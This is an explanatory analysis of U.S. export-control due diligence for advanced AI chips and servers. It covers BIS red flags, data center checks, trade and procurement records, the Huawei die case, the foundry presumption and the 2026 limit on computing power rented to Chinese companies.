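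A signed statement also does not protect an exporter that knows the statement is false. A license applicant must tell BIS anything else it knows about the destination, use or user, even if this contradicts the statement.

Part 748 defines the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, and excludes freight forwarders and other intermediaries. This definition works well for a company that buys a server for its own research. When computing power is rented, the cloud provider receives the server, but its customers use it. A form that names the provider as the end user is probably correct, but the seller learns nothing from it about the renters, so the separate question for cloud providers is necessary.

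### The data center's attestation and a visit

The data center may belong to a different company from the one buying the servers, so it can be a second source for checking the buyer's claims. BIS advises sellers to ask the data center for a written attestation that the end user may operate there and that the facility has the infrastructure for the type of server ordered. If the data center does not or cannot affirm that it has the necessary power, cooling and space, that is another red flag.

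A buyer needs a forged letter or an accomplice at the data center to fake this attestation. A buyer that owns the data center needs neither, because the same people can sign both documents. BIS also asks about the "type of server" but not the number, so a data center with room for ten H100 servers could truthfully sign for a customer that has ordered 250. A careful seller would include the quantity and the required electrical power in the letter.

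BIS calls it a best practice for suppliers to visit the data center, or to have independent, certified auditors confirm the attestations. It does not specify which certification the auditors need, when the visit should happen or whether anyone should return later. Before delivery, a visitor can check whether the building exists, has enough power and cooling, and has space set aside for the customer, but counting the servers and comparing their serial numbers with the invoice has to wait until they arrive.

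A visit is harder to fake than a letter, but a buyer could still show the visitor a hall that another company has rented. The seller can reduce this risk by asking the data center's operator to identify the buyer's space and checking the answer against the lease. Even then, the buyer can move the servers the day after a visit. A visit before delivery takes place while the seller can still cancel the order, but only a visit after delivery can show that the servers arrived.

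### What 10 megawatts means in chips

Finally, BIS advises sellers to find out whether a data center can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, and says that data centers at or above this level "merit additional scrutiny". It does not explain what that scrutiny should involve.

An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10.2 kilowatts at full load, and 10 megawatts is 10,000 kilowatts:

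10,000 ÷ 10.2 ≈ 980 servers

980 × 8 ≈ 7,800 chips

This counts only the servers' own electricity. If 10 megawatts had to supply the whole building, and cooling and other equipment added 30 percent to what the servers use, it would power about 750 servers, or 6,000 chips. The guidance's wording, "servers containing advanced ICs greater than 10 megawatts", fits the higher figure better but is not entirely clear.

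An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800, so 7,800 of them have a combined TPP of about 124 million. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold in the November 2026 rule on providing computing power to Chinese companies as 12 million, about a tenth of that total. Newer chips generally do more computing with the same electricity, so a limit in megawatts allows more computing power over time.

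BIS thus worries about data centers with too little power and about those with a lot. If a data center cannot run the servers, the buyer probably means to send them somewhere else. If it can run thousands of them, the servers may well stay, but a Chinese company could rent enough of them to train a large AI model. A seller that finds plenty of power therefore still has to ask who will use the servers.

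### What has changed since May 2025

As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have revised or replaced the guidance, but it has changed related rules. The guidance treats an unknown parent company as a red flag. The May 2026 statement on foreign subsidiaries clarified that a seller who identifies the parent and finds it is in Shenzhen still needs a license to ship.

The November 2026 rule has also made parts of the list out of date. It extended the license requirement to five countries, including Malaysia, that are not in the groups named in BIS's red flag about the purchaser's address. A seller that followed the 2025 text literally would miss them. BIS's suggested customer notice is incomplete for the same reason.

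In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security writes that chip exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories "are required to perform robust due diligence on their customers" as part of complying with the new control on rented computing power. This includes looking for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. On its face, that wording covers minority shareholders as well as the ultimate parent, which goes further than the ownership question in the 2025 guidance.

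### An order for 2,000 chips

Suppose that in September 2026 a cloud company in Malaysia asks a U.S. server maker for 250 H100 servers, which contain 2,000 chips. The company was founded in August 2025 and has never bought from this seller. Malaysia is not yet on the list of destinations that require a license, so the sale can go ahead without one if the company has no parent in a D:5 country or Macau and no other restriction applies.

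| Check | What the seller finds | An answer that would help | What would stop the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales history and age | No purchases before October 2022, because the company did not exist | The founders ran another hosting business and have signed contracts with customers | The company cannot explain why it needs 2,000 chips |
| Ownership | A holding company in Singapore owns all the shares | Registry records lead to a family in Singapore | The company refuses to name the owner, or the owner is in Shenzhen and there is no license |
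| Office | The address in Kuala Lumpur is a virtual office | Staff work at the data center and use the office for mail | The company has no other premises and its staff cannot say where they work |
| Website | A Chinese-language page offers computing power to customers in China, and the English page does not mention them | The company discloses its Chinese customers and what they will use the chips for | The company denies having such customers and deletes the page |
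| Consignee | A freight forwarder will take delivery | The data center confirms that it expects the servers | The forwarder has instructions to send them to Hong Kong |
| Certification | An outside sales agent has signed it | The chief executive signs a new one with all the details | Nobody at the company will sign |
| Data center | The company says it has leased space in Johor | The operator confirms the lease and shows a visitor the space | The operator has never heard of the company |

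The seller can do the electricity calculation before anyone travels. The 250 servers need about 2.55 megawatts, or around 3.3 megawatts if cooling and other equipment add the same 30 percent. If the company has leased 3 megawatts of power for servers, the order fits. If it has leased half a megawatt, it can run only 49 of the servers and lacks power for the other 201. If the company says it plans to expand, the seller could ship 49 now and wait for a second lease before shipping the rest.

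The order is well below 10 megawatts, but BIS's threshold applies to the whole data center. If the building in Johor can power 12 megawatts of servers, it merits additional scrutiny even though this customer would use only about a fifth of that. The seller might ask which companies rent the rest, and whether any of them has the same owners as the cloud company.

Some red flags remain even when the buyer answers every question well. A company founded in 2025 cannot show that it bought chips in 2021, so the seller can only judge whether the other information explains why a new business wants so many. If the company discloses that it has Chinese customers, the seller would still have to ask whether they were training AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

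BIS also leaves out the obvious question of how the customer will pay. None of the eleven red flags on its list concerns money, although its older guidance treats an unusual offer of cash as a red flag. This order would cost tens of millions of dollars, and a year-old company would need a lender, an investor or a large advance from one of its own customers. Finding out who is providing the money could reveal someone missing from the certification, such as a Chinese company that has paid in advance for most of the computing power.

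If the family in Singapore owns the company, the lease is genuine and the other answers are consistent, the server maker could reasonably ship. It should keep the documents and record why it accepted each answer, since BIS may later ask what the server maker knew at the time.

From November 19, 2026, the same answers would not be enough. The server maker would need a license because the company's parent is in Singapore, although Morrison Foerster mentions a conditional 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way. The application would have to name every party to the sale, and BIS could demand a signed statement from the customer. Under Part 748, the server maker would also have to report any important change in the facts while the license was valid, even after shipping some of the servers.

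## What public information and market data should exporters review, and what can they show?

In the Malaysian order for 250 servers, the customer supplied most of the answers itself, so the seller needs to check them against evidence that someone else collected. BIS posted its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) on October 28, three weeks after the first chip controls. There, BIS wrote that "appropriate due diligence" includes reviewing publicly available information, the capability of the items, proprietary market data and end-use statements.

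### A list for people who deal with chip factories

BIS wrote the list for people who supply or service chip factories in China. Under § 744.6(c)(2) of the EAR, a "U.S. person" needs a license to deliver equipment to certain advanced factories there, authorize such a delivery, or service the equipment, even if the equipment is not subject to the EAR. U.S. persons include citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under U.S. law, and anyone in the United States. An American engineer at a Japanese toolmaker could therefore need a license to repair one of its machines in Shanghai.

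The engineer has to find out whether the factory makes chips advanced enough for the rule to apply. The license requirement holds even if the engineer does not know. The engineer can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion on the factory.

The engineer can use market data to answer the question fairly well. Commercial databases list chip factories by location, owner, product, production technology and monthly output. Factory owners advertise their technology to attract customers, and research firms take finished chips apart to see how the factory made them. The equipment's capability is also evidence, because few companies would pay for the most precise machines to make simple chips. The engineer can check all of this against any signed statement from the factory's managers that they make only older kinds of chips.

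The data can still be too coarse to show which building a machine is for. BIS treats each building as a separate facility, so a campus could have a restricted building that makes 14-nanometer chips next to an unrestricted one that makes older 28-nanometer chips. An exporter could not tell the two apart using a database that lists only the campus. If both production lines are in one building, the rule covers the whole building.

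A year-old database entry for a chip factory is probably still right, because a factory costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and stays where it is, but a server can leave its data center the day after a researcher records it there. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) recounts that in May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed reports of diversion and pointed out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. Freight companies routinely move heavier things. On December 3, 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them.

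Exporters can also learn less from a server's capabilities than from a factory machine's. An H100 server works equally well in Johor and Shenzhen, so its specifications help a seller judge whether the order suits the buyer but not whether the server will stay where it is delivered.

BIS did not explicitly mention market data in the seven actions it recommended to chip sellers in May 2025. A chip seller can reasonably treat the 2022 list as good practice, but it would be an overstatement to say that BIS has told every chip seller to buy commercial datasets.

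### Registries and websites

A company registry typically records a company's name, date of incorporation, registered address and directors, and often its shareholders. Most registries check little of what companies file. Some places, such as the British Virgin Islands, do not publish shareholders.

Changes in a registry entry can reveal more than the entry itself. A smuggler who buys a dormant company gets an old date of incorporation, but usually has to register new directors and perhaps a new name or line of business. If a company founded in 2014 replaced all its directors three months before ordering 250 servers, the seller should treat it as a new company.

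A buyer can easily fake a website but has less control over the older copies kept by the Internet Archive and similar services. These might show that a supposed cloud provider sold garden furniture until the previous spring. Job advertisements are also useful, because a company that runs thousands of servers needs technicians near the data center. These sources can help an exporter judge whether the buyer's business is real, but they don't show what the buyer will do with the chips.

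### Securities filings and Nvidia's sales in Singapore

Publicly traded companies have to publish accounts and risk lawsuits and penalties if they mislead investors, so their filings are more dependable than a website. But most shell companies and small cloud providers are not publicly traded, and the companies that are traded mostly report totals, which are easy to misread.

Nvidia's filing for fiscal 2025, the year that ended in January 2025, is the best-known example. Caro gives the figures: Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of its revenue, to customers billed in Singapore, while shipments to Singapore were less than 2 percent. Nvidia (2025) put its total revenue for the year at $130.5 billion, so:

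2 percent × $130.5 billion ≈ $2.6 billion

$23.7 billion − $2.6 billion = $21.1 billion

Customers billed in Singapore thus had at least $21.1 billion of goods sent elsewhere. Using the billing figure to estimate how many chips were in Singapore would overstate the number by a factor of nine or more.

The gap added to suspicions that Singapore was a major transit point for chips bound for China. In February 2025, the Singaporean minister Tan See Leng said that goods physically delivered to the country accounted for less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025). Nvidia attributed the gap to customers using Singapore to centralize their invoicing, and said the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere".

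That explanation is plausible, since many multinational companies handle their Asian purchases through a Singapore office, but it leaves out where the goods went. A U.S. cloud company that pays from Singapore for servers in Japan and a smuggler who pays from Singapore for servers bound for Shenzhen would both add to the same total. To tell them apart, someone would have to check the delivery address for each order, which Nvidia and its partners have but readers of the filing do not.

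Nvidia now reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters. In its fiscal 2026 accounts, customers based outside the United States accounted for 31 percent of revenue, down from 41 percent in fiscal 2025 and 48 percent in fiscal 2024. The falling share does not show that fewer chips went abroad, because Nvidia's total revenue grew. It more than doubled in fiscal 2025, and revenue from foreign customers rose from about $29 billion to about $54 billion. Chips sold to American customers can also end up abroad, for example in servers installed in Malaysia.

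Customers' headquarters are more relevant to the ultimate-parent test than their billing addresses. But many of Nvidia's direct customers are distributors and server makers, which sell to other companies, and Nvidia acknowledges that "the end customer and shipping location may be different". These totals are almost useless to a server maker deciding whether to ship to a particular buyer.

### Chinese universities' purchases

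Public bodies in many countries publish their tenders and the resulting contracts. These records usually list the buyer, goods, price, winning supplier and date. The buyer publishes them to account for how it spends public money, so it has less reason to invent details than a customer filling in an exporter's form.

In China, these records show restricted chips reaching universities on the Entity List. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from that year for Reuters. One, dated October 21, shows that the management school of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200 chips from Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000. The university does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites and has been on the Entity List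 since 2001.

The university also rented chips. In January 2026, its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, each worth about 441,000 yuan, for access to servers with eight H200s. If each contract covered one server, renting eight chips for seven months cost about as much as the management school later paid for a single chip. In April, another institute at the university paid 375,000 yuan for computing services that required at least 24 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to simulate structures and fluid flow.

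Baptista found similar purchases at other universities. Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September for 769,800 yuan, and Wuhan University of Technology bought a server with one H100 in June for 355,000 yuan. CNN found that at least six universities on the U.S. blacklist reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two of them in the last few months, as quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Baptista and CNN may have counted some of the same purchases.

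The records are good evidence that the universities obtained the chips or access to them. Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfill an order before announcing the winner, but an announcement doesn't prove delivery. The records are much weaker evidence of how the chips got there, since Baptista found little in them about where the processors came from or where the rented servers were running.

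That gap has mattered more since January 2026, when BIS began to allow some H200 exports to China. Shaanxi Bosuan could have sold the university smuggled chips, or chips that another Chinese company had imported with a license. Either way, the sale to the university would have needed a license, which BIS normally refuses. But a seller outside China may have missed a red flag if the chips were smuggled, whereas if they were imported with a license, the exporter's license was real and the problem arose later. The records also do not show whether the chips in the rental contracts were exported under the January policy, for which BIS requires safeguards against remote access by blacklisted organizations.

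The supplier's name is the most useful detail in such a record for an exporter. If Shaanxi Bosuan or one of its directors later appears as a customer's shareholder or as the consignee of a shipment, the exporter has a serious red flag. But the tender lists only the last seller in a chain that may include several companies, and Reuters could not find contact details for Shaanxi Bosuan. A serial number would let Nvidia identify the chip's first buyer.

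The number of such records is also a poor measure of the size of the trade. Private companies don't have to publish what they buy, and a military buyer can keep its purchases secret. A university whose tender is reported in the news can word the next one more vaguely, for example as "computing equipment".

### Distributors' sales reports

Chipmakers that sell through distributors often require them to report who bought which products and in what quantity. These point-of-sale reports are the most direct kind of proprietary market data because they cover the chipmaker's own goods. They can identify buyers one step further down the supply chain than the chipmaker's own invoices do.

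They also let a manufacturer check for missing servers. If a distributor has bought 100 servers, reports selling 60 and has 20 in its warehouse, 20 are unaccounted for. The distributor may have an innocent explanation, such as a late report, but the manufacturer knows to ask about those 20.

*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes in unusual detail how chipmakers handle such data. It covers AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, whose chips had repeatedly turned up in Russian weapons. Most of these chips were much cheaper and more common than AI chips, but the companies had the same difficulty learning where their products went after distributors sold them.

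After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Analog Devices reviewed its compliance program and concluded that sales through brokers and resale on other companies' websites carried a high risk of diversion. It stopped such sales and set up a "Grey Market Mitigation Team" to look for red flags in point-of-sale data, undelivered orders and stock levels. The company told the subcommittee that the team had blocked $66 million of sales in fiscal 2023. Such data can therefore lead a company to act, though some of the blocked sales may have been to honest customers.

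A distributor can also lie in its reports. In November 2023 AMD decided to audit its distributors to check whether they were really selling to the customers they named. Even an accurate report usually covers only the distributor's sale to its own customer. In the journey from California to Malaysia, the distributor in Singapore could truthfully report a sale to the Malaysian data center without knowing that a truck collected the servers a month later.

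### Trade records

Trade records can show goods moving between companies the manufacturer has never heard of. When goods enter or leave a country, someone files a customs declaration that lists the importer, often the foreign supplier, and the goods' description, quantity, value and customs code. Some governments release these records, and data firms clean them up and sell access.

The customs codes come from the Harmonized System, which nearly all trading countries share up to the sixth digit. No six-digit code corresponds to 3A090 or 4A090 on the U.S. control list. Computer servers commonly fall under 8471.50, whether they contain eight H100s or one ordinary processor, so an analyst has to rely on the description, if it gives a model number, or on the price. For example, ten units under 8471.50 with a total value of $2.8 million cost $280,000 each, which is far too much for ordinary office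 servers and about right for machines with eight advanced chips.

Coverage of shipments varies widely by country. Data firms sell shipment records from countries such as India, Vietnam and Mexico. The United States releases manifests for imports that arrive by sea, but not for those that arrive by air, as expensive chips usually do. Companies can also ask it to withhold their names. Singapore, Hong Kong and the members of the European Union generally publish totals by product and country without naming companies. If a server passes through three countries, an analyst may see only one of the crossings.

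Shipments can also take weeks or months to appear in commercial databases, so a search shows only a customer's earlier activity. Smugglers can use a new company every few shipments. If a search finds nothing, the customer could be honest, new, or based in a country that does not release data.

Smugglers can also make trade records unreliable by declaring AI servers as cheap computer parts, understating their value to hide what they are, or carrying chips across the border in luggage without declaring them. Trade records are therefore most useful for catching people who declare their goods more or less honestly because they do not expect anyone to compare the entries.

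The KSE Institute, a research center at the Kyiv School of Economics, used customs data to track Russia's imports of what it calls battlefield goods. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the institute found that these imports fell from $1.04 billion a month before the 2022 sanctions to an average of $565 million a month in the following six months, then recovered to $932 million a month in January to October 2023.

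Export totals for individual countries can also be a warning sign, but only where normal trade is small. The four chipmakers' combined exports to Kazakhstan, measured in units, were more than 550 times higher in 2023 than in 2021, and their exports to Armenia rose nearly twelvefold. Those increases were hard to explain without the war. Exports to China and Hong Kong fell over the same period, yet researchers attributed the vast majority of the chips still reaching Russia to these two places. Their ordinary trade was so large that the diverted goods made no visible difference to the total.

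A seller of AI servers has the same difficulty with Malaysia. Companies are building many legitimate data centers there, so everyone expects shipments to rise sharply. The seller would have to look at individual importers to find anything suspicious.

### BIS's letters and the Trade Integrity Project

In 2024, BIS began pressing exporters to use trade records because of Russia. With the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, it had drawn up a Common High Priority List of goods that Russia wanted for its weapons. By July 2024 the list had 50 items, each defined by a six-digit customs code, which made it possible to search trade records for companies that were sending those goods to Russia.

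In March 2024, BIS began sending companies a list of foreign suppliers that had been diverting priority goods to Russia, "according to commercially available datasets" (BIS 2024, guidance of July 10). *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks*, an article in the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, reports that the list had nearly 700 suppliers and calls the messages red-flag letters. BIS calls them "supplier list" letters and uses "red flag" for a more serious warning, which requires a different response from the recipient.

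| Notice from BIS | What it tells the company | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier list letter | Certain parties present a risk of diversion, whether or not the company has dealt with them | Look for red flags and resolve any before shipping |
| Project Guardian request | Watch for a particular party, or for inquiries about a particular item | Refuse or suspend the order and contact BIS |
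| Red-flag letter | One of its own customers may have illegally passed on the same type of item before | Resolve the red flag, or else drop the deal or apply for a license |
| "Is informed" letter | Specified exports or activities now need a license | Apply for a license |

A company that receives a supplier list letter has to decide for itself whether anything is wrong with a particular order. BIS considers a red-flag letter or a Project Guardian request to be notice of a high probability of a violation, which is the threshold for knowledge under the EAR. To ship anyway, the company should have positive evidence that the customer has stopped diverting goods, and should keep a record of how it reached that conclusion. BIS will treat shipping without resolving the red flag as an aggravating factor. It will count cooperation with a Project Guardian request in the company's favor in a later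 case, even an unrelated one.

BIS did not publish its list of suppliers, so companies that had received no letter needed another way to find the names. In the July guidance, BIS "strongly encourages" anyone who trades in priority goods to screen customers against the website of the Trade Integrity Project, an initiative of the Open-Source Centre in Britain. The project uses public trade data to list companies in third countries that have shipped such goods to Russia since 2023. The list included many of the suppliers in BIS's letters. Users can search it or download it for free to compare with their own customer records.

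A match on the website does not make a sale illegal or prove that any particular product was diverted. A six-digit code can cover both a chip that Russia needs for missiles and one used in washing machines, so BIS advises exporters to look closely at the company before going ahead. A smuggler can also stay off the list for a while by registering a new company.

### What four chipmakers did with the data

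The Senate study reports that in the first quarter of 2024, BIS gave AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments customs data and asked each to check it against the companies in its distribution chain. All four found parties that posed a risk of diversion to Russia and took steps to end sales to them.

They could have done so earlier. The KSE Institute had used similar data in a June 2023 report, and several commercial screening services had added it to their products. Elina Ribakova of the Kyiv School of Economics testified that banks contacted the institute after the report to ask how they could get the data and what red flags it had found, but no chipmaker did.

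Exporters evidently get little use from a market data subscription unless they run the right searches. AMD already had a commercial risk-analysis program when BIS supplied the customs data. AMD then ran a special report in that program and found another 11 companies that might have been diverting its products. It gave their names to BIS in June 2024.

Texas Instruments used this kind of software least. It first compared customers with official lists of restricted parties and with its own lists, which it compiled largely from law enforcement reports, news stories and red flags its employees had noticed. Its employees used commercial software only to investigate possible matches, and not always then. A newly created front company would probably not have matched any of those lists. On September 8, 2024, two days before the study came out, Texas Instruments told the subcommittee that it also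 used Trade Integrity Project data. The subcommittee's staff could not tell whether it did so for every customer.

Texas Instruments also had not asked for the end user's name in some online sales, so it could not have used any dataset to connect those sales to an end user. When BIS asked who the end user was for online purchases by a person suspected of diverting goods to Russia, the company could offer only a ticked box stating that the buyer was not a military end user.

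Recovered weapons gave manufacturers another source of information. Conflict Armament Research, which examines captured and crashed weapons, sends manufacturers the markings on their chips and asks where the chips were sold. AMD took three to four months to answer, but gave the date of manufacture and, where available, the shipping date, the distributor and the intended customer. Texas Instruments received more than 100 such requests from August 2022 onward and by July 2024 had shared none of its findings. Intel answered one question about its distributors by referring to the public list on its website.

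The study gives good evidence that trade data can expose suspicious customers that list checks miss, since all four companies found some as soon as they looked. It is less clear how much this reduced Russia's supply. The study does not report how many matches were false alarms, or how quickly blocked buyers returned under other names.

Some practices had changed by the time it appeared. Texas Instruments had started working with Conflict Armament Research, Analog Devices planned to audit every distributor's export controls annually, and AMD had expanded its audits. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, told Export Compliance Daily (2024) that the subcommittee's pressure was having an effect, but that chipmakers still needed to root out "shell companies" and "shadowy startups" in their distribution networks.

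Three months later, Blumenthal cited news reports that Russia's military was still getting Texas Instruments components through front companies in Hong Kong, according to Fortune (2024). In a new report, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations called the Commerce Department's own efforts "inadequate" and said the department needed more money. The subcommittee also accused China of creating "vast, barely disguised smuggling networks" to obtain U.S. technology.

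The method that exposed Russia's suppliers is harder to use against those networks. Researchers could see individual shipments arriving in Russia and trace them to the companies that sent them. China publishes import totals but generally not the names of importers, and smugglers have every reason not to declare banned chips. Anyone looking for AI servers on their way to China must therefore rely on records from the countries they pass through, such as the Malaysian records in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore.

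## Where have fixed rules replaced the exporter's own judgment?

Registries, trade records and letters from BIS can give an exporter reason for suspicion, but the exporter still has to judge what the evidence means. BIS has replaced part of that judgment with fixed rules in three areas. Since January 2025, it has presumed that many advanced chips are controlled unless someone shows otherwise. In November 2026, it set a numerical limit on the computing power that foreign data centers can provide to Chinese companies without a license, and it extended the license requirement for advanced chips to five more countries.

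### A Huawei chip made in Taiwan

The presumption followed a case in which the diversion began at the factory. TSMC, a foundry that makes chips designed by other firms, stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, after BIS extended its rules to chips made abroad for Huawei with U.S. technology. In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, a chip for AI data centers, and found that TSMC had made its die, the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits.

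TSMC reported the discovery to the U.S. government. The die matched a design TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS wrote that, according to government sources, TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and Huawei had all of them.

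Sophgo was a real company with its own products, and it was not on the Entity List when it placed its orders. Checks of company registries and lists would have shown an ordinary customer, so the best clue was probably the design itself. BIS (2022) had told foundries, in an answer published on August 16 of that year, that design files from a new customer are a red flag if they resemble those of a company on the Entity List. These files, often in GDSII format, describe the shapes on each layer of a chip. BIS advised foundries to consider comparing every new file with their library of earlier ones.

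TSMC had made an Ascend chip for Huawei before 2020, so it could have compared that design with Sophgo's files. The comparison would have worked only if the two designs had enough in common. Such a check would find nothing if a listed company drew up a new design, or if a different foundry had made the company's earlier chips. The 2022 answer was also only advice.

### What BIS presumes about an advanced chip

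When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the foundry rule in January 2025, it explained why its red flags for foundries had been inadequate. One of them, Red Flag 19, applied to a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But a chip with fewer transistors can also exceed the limits in entry 3A090, and for those orders the red flag did not help a foundry check what the customer said. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company build it into a more powerful product.

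Foundries had trouble even when they packaged the chips themselves. Contracts could forbid them to analyze a customer's design file, and it is hard to work out a chip's performance from the file. Such contracts also weaken the 2022 advice, since a foundry barred from analyzing a design may also be barred from comparing it with others.

BIS therefore based the new rule on two facts that are easier to verify. A foundry always knows its "node", the generation of manufacturing process it is using. It can also estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the number that the process fits into a square millimeter. The rule works in four steps:

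1. The foundry checks whether it is making a logic chip, the kind that does calculations, on a process of 16 or 14 nanometers or below.
2. If so, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer made or marketed it for data centers. The part about data centers matters because weaker chips for other uses are exempt.
3. The foundry or packaging company then needs a license wherever a 3A090.a chip would need one. In January 2025 this meant every country, under the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS has since rescinded.
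4. The company can avoid the license by overcoming the presumption in one of three ways.

One way depends on who designed the chip. BIS keeps a list of approved designers, including Nvidia and Apple, and accepts them as reliable sources for a chip's technical details. It also recognizes "authorized" designers, which meet certain criteria but are not yet on the list. In the other two ways, either the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion.

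The lower number makes a real difference. Huawei's original Ascend 910 had a main die of about 456 square millimeters, and TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits roughly 90 million transistors into each one:

456 × 90 million ≈ 41 billion

A chip like this would not have triggered Red Flag 19, but it has well over 30 billion transistors. If a Chinese designer had ordered it under the new rule, the foundry would have needed a license, whatever the customer wrote about the chip's performance and whether or not the foundry had discovered any connection to Huawei.

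The count covers the finished chip, so a customer cannot get around the limit by ordering two dies of 20 billion transistors each and having them packaged together. The packaging company would have to count 40 billion. The count does not prevent anyone from mounting several smaller chips on the same circuit board, although data moves more slowly between separate chips.

The presumption also covers chips that nobody would put in a data center, such as Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor with 92 billion transistors. Apple avoids the problem because it is an approved designer, but a young company with a large, harmless chip might need a license or months of paperwork.

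### Fewer ways to overcome the presumption

In November 2026, BIS closed the two transistor-counting routes to designers from certain countries. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean trade newspaper Electronic Times, the change applies to designers located in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It also applies to designers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

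| How to overcome the presumption | Who vouches for the chip | Open to designers from these countries since November 19, 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorized designer | The designer, which BIS has approved or which meets its criteria | Yes, if the designer qualifies |
| Count by the foundry | The foundry | No |
| Count by an approved packaging company | The packaging company | No |

One source describes the rule's purpose as stopping Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces that each stay below the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security says more broadly that the U.S. government needs oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

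A designer in Singapore with a 12-billion-transistor camera chip could previously have relied on the foundry's transistor count. Now the designer must qualify as approved or authorized, or the foundry needs a license to send it the chips. 이 reports that small designers without approved status had been the main users of the routes that relied on a transistor count. The article's headline warns of harm to South Korean foundries and packaging companies. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, including Samsung.

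A foundry now waits for the government's judgment about a new customer instead of relying on its own. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers seeking approval from April 13 to December 31. After that date, applicants may count as authorized for 180 days. BIS said the extension would also give the agency more time to process applications, and expected the change to add 20 approved designers.

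### A limit of about 760 chips

Section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since November 19, 2026, applies to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips or servers to a data center if it has knowledge that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000.

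An H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

760 ÷ 8 = 95 servers

A data center could therefore rent 94 eight-chip H100 servers to Chinese companies and stay just under the limit, which a 95th server would reach. At full load, 95 servers draw a little under 1 megawatt, about a tenth of the 10-megawatt mark in the 2025 guidance. If a newer chip has twice the TPP of an H100, 380 chips would reach the limit.

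That is still a useful amount of computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That works out to about 57 days, and 760 chips would need around five months if the work divided evenly. The limit would slow such a project without preventing it, but the largest models of 2026 need far more computing power.

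The 2,000 H100s that the Malaysian cloud company orders in the earlier example have a combined TPP of about 31.6 million. The company would exceed the limit once it rented out about 38 percent of them to Chinese companies.

Splitting chips between buildings does not necessarily keep an operator under the limit, which also applies across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud provider with two linked sites in Johor has to count them together. The firm suggests that operators with several sites assess whether BIS would aggregate them, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers.

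Whether to combine the chips rented by several customers is less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in its background section to access for "an entity" headquartered in China, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H100s from the same data center, only their combined total exceeds the limit, and a cautious operator would use that total. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the aggregation method key issues for industry to raise in comments, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027.

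A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of three unrelated providers. Training one large model on all of them would be hard, because the data would have to travel between data centers over slower connections. The chips would work well for answering users' questions with an existing model, since each request can run on a few chips.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose products or posts, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. But the same H100s can run a recommender system one day and train a language model the next. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore has to know what its customer is doing with the chips, which is harder to establish than where the customer is headquartered.

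### Why the limit still depends on knowledge

The numerical limit settles how much computing power is too much, but not who will use it. The license requirement for the original sale applies only if the exporter knows at the time that the chips will serve Chinese companies above the limit. As elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability.

Suppose a server maker sells 200 H100 servers to a German-owned data center in Frankfurt in January 2027. The sale needs a license if the server maker has seen the data center's signed contract to rent most of them to a company in Hangzhou. The same sale needs no license if the data center shows contracts with European carmakers and nothing else suggests a Chinese customer.

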